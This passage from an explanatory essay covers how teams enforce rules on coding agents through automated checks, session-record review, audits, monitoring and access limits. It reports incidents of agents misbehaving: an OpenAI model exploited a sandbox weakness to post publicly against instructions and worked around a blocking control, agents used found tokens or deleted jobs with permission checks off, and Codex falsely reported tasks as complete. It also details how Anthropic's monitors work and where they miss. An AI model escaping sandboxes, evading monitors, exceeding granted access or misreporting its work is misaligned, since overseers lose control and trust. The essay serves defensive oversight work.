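The same checks provided the feedback and scored the result. ContextCov's agents were told about each flagged violation and had up to five rounds to remove it. Sharma then applied those checks to the finished patches of the other two groups, whose agents had received no feedback from them. The 88.3% therefore shows that agents can usually satisfy a check when they get its output, but it isn't an independent measure of how well they followed the rules. If a check doesn't match its rule, the ContextCov agent gets credit for satisfying it anyway, while the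 prompt-only agent loses credit for a patch that may be fine. In a sample of flags on existing code, human graders judged about one in six to be wrong.

Sharma's paper includes a second scorer, whose results are less favourable to ContextCov. When the critic model graded all the final patches, it found no fault with 30.1% of ContextCov's, 29.2% of the prompt-only agent's, and 50.3% of those revised using its own feedback. Patches thus scored best under whichever source of feedback the agents had revised them to satisfy. The critic's grading may well be poor, but a fair test of the 21-point gain needs checks that someone else wrote and the agents never saw.

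The reflection figure may also be unreliable because the paper reports the same results under both scorers, with 151 clean patches out of 300 and 1.01 complaints per patch. Two very different scorers could match by coincidence, but a copying error seems at least as likely, and Sharma doesn't comment on the match. The 67.0% from the prompt-only agent is the safer comparison.

The benchmark scores patches with its own tests, independently of ContextCov's checks. ContextCov solved 22 tasks that the prompt-only agent failed, and failed 9 that the prompt-only agent solved. This difference is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.031), but Sharma made three such comparisons without adjusting for this, and the difference would not be significant after a standard adjustment. A cautious reading is that the checks didn't reduce correctness overall.

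ContextCov's abstract reports a feedback cost 3.4 times lower than reflection's, a figure calculated per solved task. Per attempted task, ContextCov's feedback used about a third as much model input (6,292 characters against 19,455) and took 28 seconds to produce instead of 134. These figures exclude generating the 788 checks. The median task was about 30% slower with ContextCov than with no feedback.

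A smaller result counts against automated checks. *Rebuild Dossier* compared OpenCode sessions on the same task with a live hook switched on and off, and found almost no difference in behaviour. A hook can only change a session in which the agent would otherwise have broken the rule, so a team should find out how often agents break the rule before building a hook.

### False blocks and mistranslated rules

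ContextCov turns ambiguous rules into strict checks. For example, it enforces "Use pnpm" by blocking npm, yarn and bun everywhere in the project. Suppose the shop keeps an old admin tool in its own folder that still depends on npm. An agent working there overnight would hit the block repeatedly, with nobody awake to lift it. Sharma accepts this risk because a developer can see and correct a false block, while missed violations accumulate unseen. In the evaluation, pylint had the most checks of any project, at 135. The prompt-only agent solved three of pylint's six tasks, and ContextCov's agent solved none. Six tasks are far too few to show that the checks caused the difference, and Sharma found no general sign that rules had trapped the agent, but a team with a long rules file might watch for agents getting stuck.

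Sharma also suggests that a blocked agent could propose a correction to the rules file. That seems reasonable as long as a person approves the correction, as Aliabadi required in his repository. Without that approval, an agent could get around a rule by rewriting it.

An error in translating a rule into a check is harder to notice when it makes the check too lenient than when it makes the check block permitted actions. Dang and colleagues review each rule's precondition separately because one that is too narrow hides violations. For R4, a check that recognised only `DROP TABLE` would report perfect compliance even if the agent emptied tables with `DELETE`.

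*TellOnce* (2026), a system that turns developers' corrections into lasting rules, tests its checks more carefully than ContextCov does. Before a check goes live, TellOnce generates examples in which the agent follows the rule, breaks it or falls outside it. A separate model call labels the examples without access to the intended answers. The check becomes active only if the labels match those answers and the check gets every example right. A clear rule without a reliable check stays as written guidance. If a rule's meaning remains ambiguous, TellOnce deactivates it and hides it from the agent, whereas ContextCov would enforce the strict reading. Strict enforcement is tolerable for a rule like R1, where a wrong block wastes a few seconds. For most other ambiguous rules, asking the person who wrote them would be better than either approach.

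### When the rules file changes

ContextCov gives each rule an identifier computed from its heading path and wording. If a developer edits one section, only the rules in that section get new checks. Renaming a heading changes the path of every rule under it, so those rules get new checks even though their wording is the same.

The more serious case is a project that changes while its rules file stays the same. If the shop moves its database code from `src/db/` to `src/data/`, R2 keeps its wording and identifier, but the old check still looks for imports from the now-empty folder, so it passes every commit. A team can guard against this by keeping a small file that deliberately breaks the rule and occasionally confirming that the check still catches it.

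Out-of-date guidance also causes trouble when no check enforces it. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Xu and Wu found that Claude Code and Codex followed a stale instruction file in about 90% of choices. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex rewrote working code to match the file, and in 17 of those the project's tests then failed. An import check run on the existing code would probably have exposed the conflict first, by flagging code known to be correct. Sharma recommends that teams run each new check on the whole repository and look at what fails before they merge the new rule.

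Hooks also need upkeep. Codex runs a team's hook only after the developer has reviewed and trusted its exact definition, so every change needs fresh approval. This protects people from malicious hooks in projects they download, but an improved R4 hook won't run on a colleague's machine until the colleague approves it. Hooks that an organisation's administrators install centrally don't need this approval, and developers can't switch them off.

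### Blocking or warning

Whether a check blocks should depend on how often it is wrong and how hard the violation is to undo. The R1 check is nearly always right and a wrong block does little harm, so it can block. The R2 check can send a message after each edit and become a hard requirement only before merge, because an agent may have good reason to break the rule for a few minutes while moving code. A judge model's verdict on whether a function "respects the design" should stay a warning, as in ContextCov. The R4 check should stop and ask a person even though it will misfire on harmless commands, because an unnecessary question takes ten seconds to answer and a missed deletion may lose the shop's orders. Too many unnecessary questions would still do damage, since people start to approve commands without reading them.

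In an unattended session, the agent may ignore a warning and continue, so the team should also send it somewhere a person will see it, such as the description of the proposed change.

### How defenders answer the objections

Critics say that checks misread rules. Defenders answer that models misread them too, and that nobody can inspect a model's reading in advance, whereas a generated check is a short program that a developer can read. A developer who opens the R2 check can see whether it follows chains of imports and, if it doesn't, correct it once for every later session. This is probably the defenders' best argument, but it assumes that developers open the checks, which may be unrealistic given that ContextCov produced 788 of them for 12 projects.

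Supporters of automated checks respond to the complaint about gaps by placing checks at several points. If an agent bypasses the R1 hook by calling npm through its full path, a commit-time check or, later, continuous integration can still find the stray version list. An agent may also learn to satisfy a check while defeating its purpose, but it can do the same with a written rule. Layering works for R1 and R2 because violations leave traces in the finished code. It helps much less with R4, where every later check runs after the deletion.

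Most advocates of automated checks would keep the written rule too. The sentence in AGENTS.md lets the agent choose pnpm on its first try, and the hook catches the mistake when it doesn't. A hook that finds nothing wrong usually adds nothing to the model's context, so a team can check fifty rules without lengthening its rules file. Building the checks and keeping them correct takes work, which is easiest to justify for rules that agents break often or that cause serious harm when broken.

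## The case for reviewing records of what agents did

Suppose a developer asks the shop's agent why the checkout page is slow. The agent copies two thousand real orders into a file, uploads it to a public website that diagnoses slow databases, and uses the answer to fix the page. It has used pnpm, respected the database layer, run the tests and deleted nothing. Every check passes and the finished code is good. But customers' addresses are now on a third party's server, and the team could find out how they got there only by reading the session record.

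Supporters of reviewing records argue that some violations, such as skipping the tests that R3 requires, show only in the record. They also say that a team can write rules and checks only for problems it has thought of, while a person who reads what the agent did can recognise a problem that no rule covers and write the missing rule.

Anthropic's experience supports the second point. The company put Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, through a new 24-hour review before employees could use it widely as an agent. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. After Claude models got into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic also admitted that its auditing before release had not revealed that the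 models would behave this badly.

### OpenAI's agent that posted to public GitHub

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports on limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model took part in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions were to open a pull request on GitHub. After finding an improvement to the training method, the model followed the contest's instructions. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, an isolated environment meant to block outside access, then opened a pull request on the public repository. OpenAI soon closed the request, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

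In another task, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the servers that ran the evaluation. When a control blocked it, the model worked around the control and wrote that it was doing so, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. Someone reading the whole session is more likely to notice this than a hook that receives one command at a time, which will often miss it.

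The model broke an explicit instruction by posting to GitHub, but the session record is still useful because it can show that the cause was a conflict between two sets of instructions. A team that knew only about the pull request might have restated the Slack rule more emphatically without resolving the conflict.

OpenAI paused access to the model and made several changes before restoring it. It turned the failures into new tests and gave users better tools for inspecting a session. It had also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, so it trained the model to remember them better. (McMillan saw compliance decline within much shorter sessions.) OpenAI also added a monitor that reads the whole session as it develops. If the monitor finds signs that the model is getting around a user's constraint or a safety boundary, it can pause the session and alert the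 user, who decides whether to continue.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved. It says the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour and missed only low-severity cases. However, it gives no counts, and a replayed session doesn't always go the same way. One of the misses it rated low-severity was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill if it hadn't timed out. A team that counts near misses as incidents would probably have rated it higher. OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it reported no serious circumvention since.

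### What a session record has to contain

The file that a harness stores covers only part of what a reviewer needs. For the shop, a complete record would contain the following.

| Content | A question it can settle |
|---|---|
| The developer's instructions, including later messages | Did someone tell the agent to use npm this time? |
| The version of the rules file that the harness loaded | Did the agent have the old R4 or the new one? |
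| Every command and tool call, in order, with times | Did the tests run after the last edit? |
| The results, including errors | Did the tests pass, or did the harness cut them off? |
| The changes to files | Which edit introduced the forbidden import? |
| Approvals: who gave them, when, and what they saw | Did the developer agree to this deletion, in this database? |
| The model, the harness version and the permission settings | Did the lapses begin with an update? |

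The record must include the version of the rules file in force during the session, because a reviewer might otherwise judge the session by a rule the team added later. A Git commit ID is enough for a shared file, but the team also needs a copy of any personal instructions that the harness loaded. If the agent delegates part of the work to sub-agents, the record must include their sessions too.

The agent must not be able to alter these records. A coding agent often runs commands with the developer's own permissions, so it can edit or delete files on the developer's disk. Even without a motive to hide anything, an agent told to free disk space might well delete old logs. A record that the agent could have changed can't settle whether the agent broke a rule. The usual remedy is to send each event, as it happens, to a separate server where the agent's account can add entries but can't change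 or remove them. Because a missing record looks the same as a session that never took place, the team should also compare the number of records with an independent count, such as the sessions on the model provider's bill.

Anthropic had to investigate one incident without a record of what the agent did. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security analyst's blog post about the company's report of the same name, describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic did not log this employee's AI use. Out-of-date instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People noticed because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this.

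### Four layers of review

Nobody can read every session, so teams that review records usually combine cheap methods that cover everything with expensive ones that cover a little. For the shop, the layers would be:

1. **Fixed queries.** Ordinary programs search every record for known patterns, such as an npm command, or a deletion with no approval before it. Unlike a hook, a query also works on the past. Once the team learns about the uploaded orders, it can search last month's sessions for other uploads.
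2. **A judge model.** The model reads each session alongside the rules and flags possible violations. The team can also ask it an open question, such as whether the agent did anything the developer would not have expected.
3. **Human reading of flagged sessions.** A person decides whether each flag is a violation, an incident, both or neither.
4. **Human reading of a random sample of unflagged sessions.** This tests the queries and the judge model, since it is the only layer that looks at what they passed over.

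Suppose the shop's agents run 10,000 sessions in a quarter and break a rule in 1% of them. The judge model catches 80% of the violations and wrongly flags 2% of the other sessions.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with a violation | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sessions without one | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

About seven in ten of the flagged sessions are false alarms, even though the judge model wrongly flags only about 2% of clean sessions. Clean sessions outnumber violations by 99 to 1, so even this small error rate produces more false flags than correct ones. Reading all 278 flagged sessions at ten minutes each takes about 46 hours. If only 10 of the 10,000 sessions contained a violation, the same judge model would flag about 208 sessions, and only 8 of those flags would be correct. The judge model also flags 2.8% of all sessions, nearly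 three times the true violation rate, so the team has to correct for its errors before reporting a compliance rate.

The 20 missed violations are among the 9,722 unflagged sessions. If people read 300 of these sessions at random, they will find an average of 0.6 violations and have about a 53% chance of finding none. Finding none is therefore poor evidence that the judge model is working. It shows, with 95% confidence, only that the judge model missed at most about 95 violations, and a judge model that missed 95 and caught 80 would have caught fewer than half. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 20, people would have to read about 1,350 sessions.

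The random sample is still worth reading because it can expose a judge model that fails badly. If the judge had missed 300 violations, the same sample would contain about nine of them. The team can also focus its reading on sessions where it suspects misses. Suppose all 20 misses concern R4 and lie among 1,000 unflagged sessions that touched the database. A sample of 300 from that group would contain six on average, and the chance of finding none would be less than one in a thousand. This doesn't help with misconduct that nobody has anticipated, because the team wouldn't know which sessions to focus on.

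### How Anthropic monitors its own agents

Anthropic uses several of these layers on its employees' agents. Its February 2026 Risk Report lists informal monitoring during ordinary use, automatic monitoring of Claude Code sessions after the fact, monitoring of pull requests, and security monitoring. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives the share of internal traffic that two automated monitors built on Claude models read afterwards.

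| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from common agent harnesses | the model's output | all |
| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | the model's output | 5% |
| Consequential tool calls from common coding-agent harnesses | input and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | input and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | input and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

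A second stage filters out false alarms and passes about 50 sessions a week to researchers, who review them by hand. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system in February and March 2026 and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic has fixed some of them.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the published system card for Mythos Preview, lists what such monitoring found. The model got around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single outputs) and transferred data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002%. These figures include only the cases the monitors caught, so the true rates may be higher. If one completion in 10,000 were a real case, a judge model that wrongly flagged 2% of clean completions would raise 200 false alarms for every real case, which is presumably why Anthropic needs the second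 stage.

The system had a large gap. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the system missed evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. The company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thezvi objects that Anthropic did not notice its models' unintended internet access until events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old transcripts. The later investigation was possible because Anthropic had kept records, which is a good argument for keeping them, but the delay shows that records are of little use until someone reads them.

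Human reviewers make mistakes too. Anthropic found that some reviewers had dismissed correct flags on training environments (the tasks on which a model practises) as false alarms, so the flawed environments stayed in use for longer. A reviewer who has just found that seven of ten flags were false alarms could easily dismiss a correct flag on one of the shop's sessions.

Since the incidents, Anthropic has extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It has also added a classifier to high-risk evaluations. If an agent tries to escape the test environment, the classifier can block the command before it runs, end the task and alert a person. Like OpenAI, Anthropic has moved part of its monitoring from reading finished records to interrupting live sessions. In doing so, it concedes the main objection to review, which is that review comes too late for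 a rule like R4.

### Audits

A review looks for sessions in which an agent broke a rule, while an audit is a periodic test of whether the rules, checks and reviews are working at all. A quarterly audit of the shop might go like this:

1. The auditor draws 40 merged changes at random from the project's history. The team doesn't get to choose them.
2. For each change, the auditor finds the session that produced it.
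3. From the session record, the auditor finds which version of AGENTS.md the harness loaded and notes which rules applied.
4. The auditor looks up the result of every check that should have run, and repeats the checks that only need the code.
5. The auditor finds out who approved the merge and, if the session deleted data, who approved the deletion and what they saw.
6. The auditor reports every gap, including any change that has no session record.

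Say the auditor can trace 34 of the 40 changes. A developer wrote two of the others by hand, and four came from a laptop that stopped sending its records in August. The laptop is the most important finding, because every weekly review since August has left it out. If the auditor had replaced the untraceable changes with traceable ones, the report would have shown no problem.

An agent can also delete customers' orders without changing any code, so no sample of merged changes will contain that session. For R4, the auditor should therefore pick some deletions from the database's own log and look for the session that made each one and the approval for it.

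The auditor can also test every control with a deliberate violation, like the file that tests the R2 check, because a control can be off for a long time without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a fault that, from May 2025 to April 2026, let about 50,000 outside contractors use Anthropic's models without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. The setting that disabled the filters also stopped the system from logging what they would have flagged, so the fault did not show in the logs. A single test request would probably have exposed it.

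The auditor should be someone who didn't write the rules or the checks, doesn't report to the people who did, and can take records directly from storage. In most companies, a developer from another team would qualify. A judge model can help with the tracing, but if the team uses the same model for its weekly reviews, the audit will tend to repeat that model's errors.

An inside auditor isn't independent enough when people outside the company have to rely on the result. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the danger of harmful autonomous action by Anthropic's models, and the company published it with an internal review and an independent one by METR. It also matters who can order an outside review and whether they do. As thezvi notes, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of its governing bodies, had the authority to request an external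 review of the August report but didn't request one. Anthropic has since committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and plans to publish a policy proposal in December 2026 that covers how to fund such evaluators and protect their independence.

### Whether people have time to review

Reviewers may already have more work than they can do properly. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

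The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with automated AI review grew from about 19% to 84%.

The data come from one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, and the review figures are trends over time, so AI may not be the only cause. AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review as other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. The share of reverted changes didn't rise, but He and colleagues caution that reverts miss many defects and incidents.

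Evidence from open-source projects is mixed on how much human review AI-assisted pull requests get. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI repositories from 224 organisations. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use had a human review throughout the study period, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use. That gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so a few prolific contributors probably account for it. Among contributors whom the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% before coding agents came into use. In the *On Autopilot?* (2026) sample, most pull requests that a person wrote with AI closed without any explicit review.

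All these figures are about code review, and the record of a session can be far longer than the code change that came out of it. People who approve code without a comment are unlikely to read sessions closely too. Supporters of review can reply that people should read fewer sessions and read them well. The team could set a weekly number that people have time to read, as Anthropic in effect does with its 50, and have the judge model rank the flagged sessions by possible harm. Once people have confirmed the same problem several times, a developer can turn it into a fixed query or a hook, so that nobody has to read sessions to find it. A weekly limit will leave some flagged sessions unread, and the team should at least report how many. He and colleagues similarly recommend that companies decide in advance which code changes may skip human review and keep track of the code that people no longer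 read.

### Surveillance of developers

A record of what the agent did also shows what the developer asked for, when, and how often they had to ask again. An employer could use it to rank staff. Using anonymised data for research, He and colleagues linked each developer's monthly AI use to their pull requests and, for most current employees, to their job role. Their method shows how easily a company could do this. They also mention that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools, so developers have some reason to worry that usage data might be used against them.

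Reviewing records is sometimes meant to monitor people as well as agents. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic aims to move towards "eyes on everything" by January 2027. It wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for concerning behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI".

Supporters of review answer that a team can limit who opens session records and for what purpose. It can also log every access, keep the records out of performance reviews, and store codes instead of names until somebody opens an incident. A team can answer many questions without anyone reading an individual's sessions. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people with a method it describes as privacy-preserving. The shop could use a similar method to measure how often its agents break R1. But R4 requires an auditor to find out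 whether a particular developer approved a particular deletion, and such a method couldn't show that.

Deleting records early protects developers too, but it conflicts with auditing. If the shop deletes its records after 30 days, a quarterly audit can't trace most of the changes it samples. One compromise is to delete most of each conversation after a month and keep the commands, check results and approvals for longer. The promise not to use records in performance reviews is harder to guarantee, because it is itself only a written rule and developers have to trust their employer to follow it. Without that trust, some will work in tools the company doesn't log, and reviews will miss those sessions.

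## The case for limiting what agents can reach

A reviewer can use a session record to work out how the shop's orders disappeared, but not to recover them. People who want to limit access therefore conclude that some actions should be impossible for the agent, or should require a person's approval, regardless of what is in the rules file. Even if the shop's agent obeyed R4 in 99% of applicable cases, an excellent compliance rate, it would have an 87% chance of deleting data without approval at least once in 200 independent cases. A single such lapse could wipe out the shop's orders, whereas two lapses in 200 would hardly matter for R1.

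Developers can easily mistake a written instruction for an enforced control. Yan (2026) points out in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* that someone who writes "never" in a CLAUDE.md gets no feedback on whether anything will enforce it. By contrast, a `deny` rule in Claude Code's settings blocks a matching command before it runs.

### Putting the shop's data out of reach

The shop can start by limiting the agent's database account. Most database systems let an administrator grant the rights to read, add, change and delete rows separately. If the account has no right to delete, a delete command fails whether the agent types it or hides it inside a script, so nobody has to write a program that recognises every deletion. The right to change rows is nearly as dangerous, since an agent could overwrite every address with a blank. If the agent needs access to the live database at all, its account should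 therefore be read-only.

The tokens that programs use to log in to hosting services need the same care. DigitalOcean's *database:delete* documentation lists deleting a database as a separate permission from viewing one. According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a token at Railway, another hosting company, can cover a whole account, one workspace or one project. An agent may also use a token that nobody meant to give it, as happened when an agent deleted PocketOS's live database in April 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching for other tokens. Limiting the agent's account therefore achieves little if the agent can read a file that contains a more powerful token. The shop should run the agent in a container or on a machine that holds none of the developer's own credentials.

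Next, the shop separates its test system from its live one. The agent works with a database of invented customers, on a machine that has no password for the live database and no network connection to it. This also protects against some problems that no rule covers. An agent looking for help with a slow page can't upload two thousand real orders if it can't read any. And if a script can rebuild the test database in minutes, the team could drop test databases from R4 so that people don't have to approve harmless deletions.

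The agent could still delete data indirectly, by writing a migration (a script that changes the database's structure) that removes a column when the shop deploys it. A protected branch helps because the code host refuses direct changes to the main version of the project. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that GitHub's coding agent can push to its own branch but not directly to the default one. With the branch protected, the shop can require the person responsible for the database to approve every migration before merge, and let only the deployment system run migrations on live data. The agent needs its own account on the code host too, so that it can't approve a change in a developer's name.

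A service can also delay deletions so that people have time to reverse them, but a delay that covers only the web dashboard is little help against an agent that uses the API. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, while its API carried out the same deletion immediately. Abdelwahab says Railway has since added the delay to the API.

Backups limit the damage if all other safeguards fail, provided the agent can't reach them. If one account can delete both the database and its backups, one mistake can destroy both. The shop should keep copies under a separate account and occasionally restore one to confirm it works. The shop would still lose any orders placed since the latest copy, and the agent would still have broken R4.

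For the remaining cases, the harness can prompt a person for approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common order in which the harness applies the deny rules, then the allow rules, and requests approval for whatever is left. The paper sorts actions by whether they are reversible and how much damage a mistake would do. The shop might deny any command that drops a live table, allow the test suite, and require approval before the agent deletes rows from a test database that several developers share.

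### What a log of blocked requests shows

A gate that logs what it blocks also produces evidence about compliance. If the database refuses a deletion from the agent's account, the team learns that the agent tried to delete data without approval, without losing any data. The session record also contains the attempt, but somebody has to search for it. The agent also can't edit the gate's log if the gate runs on another machine.

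To calculate a compliance rate from the log, the team should count sessions rather than requests, because an agent may repeat a blocked request many times. The log also omits sessions in which the agent followed R4 by asking first. Suppose 18 sessions contain a deletion that a person approved and 2 contain a blocked one. The compliance rate is then 18 in 20, as long as the gate covers every way of deleting data. An empty log may mean that the agent complied, that it never had a reason to delete anything, or that the gate was off.

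### Dhuri's test of a rules file and a gate

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, a November 2026 preprint by independent researcher Sandeep Dhuri, provides the most direct comparison of a written rule with a gate. Dhuri preregistered the study, depositing his hypotheses and analysis code before the run. He wrote a 278-word rules file with standards for handling money, passwords and other sensitive matters in code. Agents worked with this file, with no file, or with a neutral file of similar length that contained no checkable rule. He turned off the vendors' permission prompts to measure the file on its own, so the study doesn't show what those prompts would have stopped.

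The main test used 20 small web applications that Dhuri built, each with a three-step task and hidden tests. Claude Code worked through all 20, while Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model each provided results on about 12. Dhuri expected the file to reduce certain kinds of bug, but he found no real bugs of those kinds in any condition, so this test couldn't have shown a benefit from the file.

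In separate repositories, Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode each met four boundaries:

- a service that refused a request, with a forbidden route that would have finished the job
- a destructive shortcut
- an instruction planted in material the agent would read
- a recommendation to install an invented package

Dhuri tested each boundary with 15 runs per condition, five for each agent. For these runs, he added one rule about the boundary to the rules file. At every boundary except the package boundary, he placed a gate in front of an imitation service. The gate was an ordinary program that checked each request against a fixed list, then blocked and logged the forbidden ones.

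Agents attempted a forbidden action in 5 of the 90 runs behind the gate, 3 without a file and 2 with the rules file. All five were OpenCode runs. They produced 11 forbidden requests, 7 of them in one run. The gate blocked every request, as expected, since Dhuri wrote the list with these requests in mind. Attempts were rare even without a file, which is more informative than the blocking. The runs with the neutral file had no gate, and agents crossed a boundary in 4 of those 60.

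The study can't show that the rules file has no effect at these boundaries. Dhuri planned to run the no-file and rules-file conditions both with and without the gate. An error in his script left the gate on in all of those runs at the three boundaries where he used it, so he couldn't measure how the file changes an agent's behaviour there without the gate. The difference between 3 attempts and 2 could easily be chance, and he did 15 runs per condition, fewer than the 20 he had required for a verdict. He also wrote the file, the repositories and the tests himself, and scored the agents' messages without a second rater.

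One result suggests that the rules file had some effect. In the destructive-shortcut runs without the file, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the repository all five times. With the file, no found token reached the service, although the gate blocked one attempt. But agents asked a person before the destructive action in 8 of 15 runs with the file and 11 of 15 without it. Both comparisons are too small to settle whether a written R4 works.

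### A clash of rules that no gate would catch

Two lines in Dhuri's file conflicted on some tasks. One required the agent to implement exactly what the task specified. The other required callers to supply a unique key to any part of a program that might receive the same request twice, such as a payment page, so that a repeated request would take effect only once. The file also instructed agents to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. Codex CLI required keys where the task hadn't specified them. The hidden tests followed the task descriptions and never sent a key, so many of them failed.

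Codex CLI scored 99.0% on the hidden tests without a file, 100% with the neutral file, and 67.7% with the rules file. The rules file changed the other three agents' scores by less than 2.5 points. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex CLI said it had finished and every test passed, although its work failed more than half of the hidden tests. Its own tests did pass, so it reported its test results correctly but was wrong that it had met the task. The 11 steps come from only four repositories, because a misreading in a repository's first step carried over to later steps, so they aren't enough to estimate how often Codex CLI would make this mistake.

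Dhuri hadn't planned the clash, and he accepts that Codex CLI's reading of the file is defensible. Claude Code and Codex CLI ran tests before their final message in all 288 steps that Dhuri could check, so a check on R3 would have passed all 11 mistaken reports. Access limits wouldn't have helped either, since an agent can add an unwanted requirement without any forbidden access.

### Whether people read permission prompts

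A prompt protects the shop's data only if the person reads it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this figure doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid professional testers each saw one clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. These results may understate how often developers would refuse, since the testers weren't working on their own projects and Anthropic published the results to support a change to its product. But developers would have to refuse several times as often as the testers did before the shop could rely on a prompt for R4.

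People describe their own habits more favourably. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. More encouragingly for R4, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

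Letting people set rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. One group could set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved most of the excessive actions when prompted. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133. The group also blocked fewer excessive actions than people who judged every action one at a time. R4 is an "ask" rule. The shop might do better with a "never" rule for the live database and a separate procedure for the rare deletion that somebody wants.

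Approval prompts fail partly because they often don't show what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not its effects. Someone who approves `python3 setup.py` approves whatever that script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most prompts in products show only the raw command. A useful prompt for R4 would name the database, the number of rows and the latest backup. People may pay more attention to questions that deserve thought. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, although many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with safety.

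Anthropic's solution is auto mode, in which a classifier model reviews risky actions in place of the person. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers. But Anthropic found that an earlier version missed 17% of a set of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated a vague instruction or an earlier approval as consent. R4 rules out that reading with "A yes covers that command only". Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

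Refusing an agent's requests may not prevent what the user meant to prevent. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. This is a good reason to restrict the database account rather than particular commands, because the restriction still applies when the agent tries something else.

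### The cost in time

Developers use agents to save time, and constant permission prompts reduce the time saved. One practitioner complained to Salerno and colleagues that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which reviews 21 research proposals and five commercial agents, found that the only alternative to prompts is often an automated reviewer that users can barely control. According to Anthropic, users start a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions with permission prompts bypassed.

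Defenders of access limits can reply that this is mainly an argument against permission prompts. A database account that can't delete orders causes no interruption until someone tries to delete one. Such limits can also reduce prompts, because a team can let the agent act freely in a test system where little can go wrong. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment.

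These limits still have drawbacks. The team has to set up the accounts and keep them correct as the shop changes. If the site fails at night, an agent with read-only access can find the fault but must wait for a person to repair the data. In a very small team, the required reviewer may be the same developer who started the agent, which makes the review much less useful.

### Rules that access limits cannot enforce

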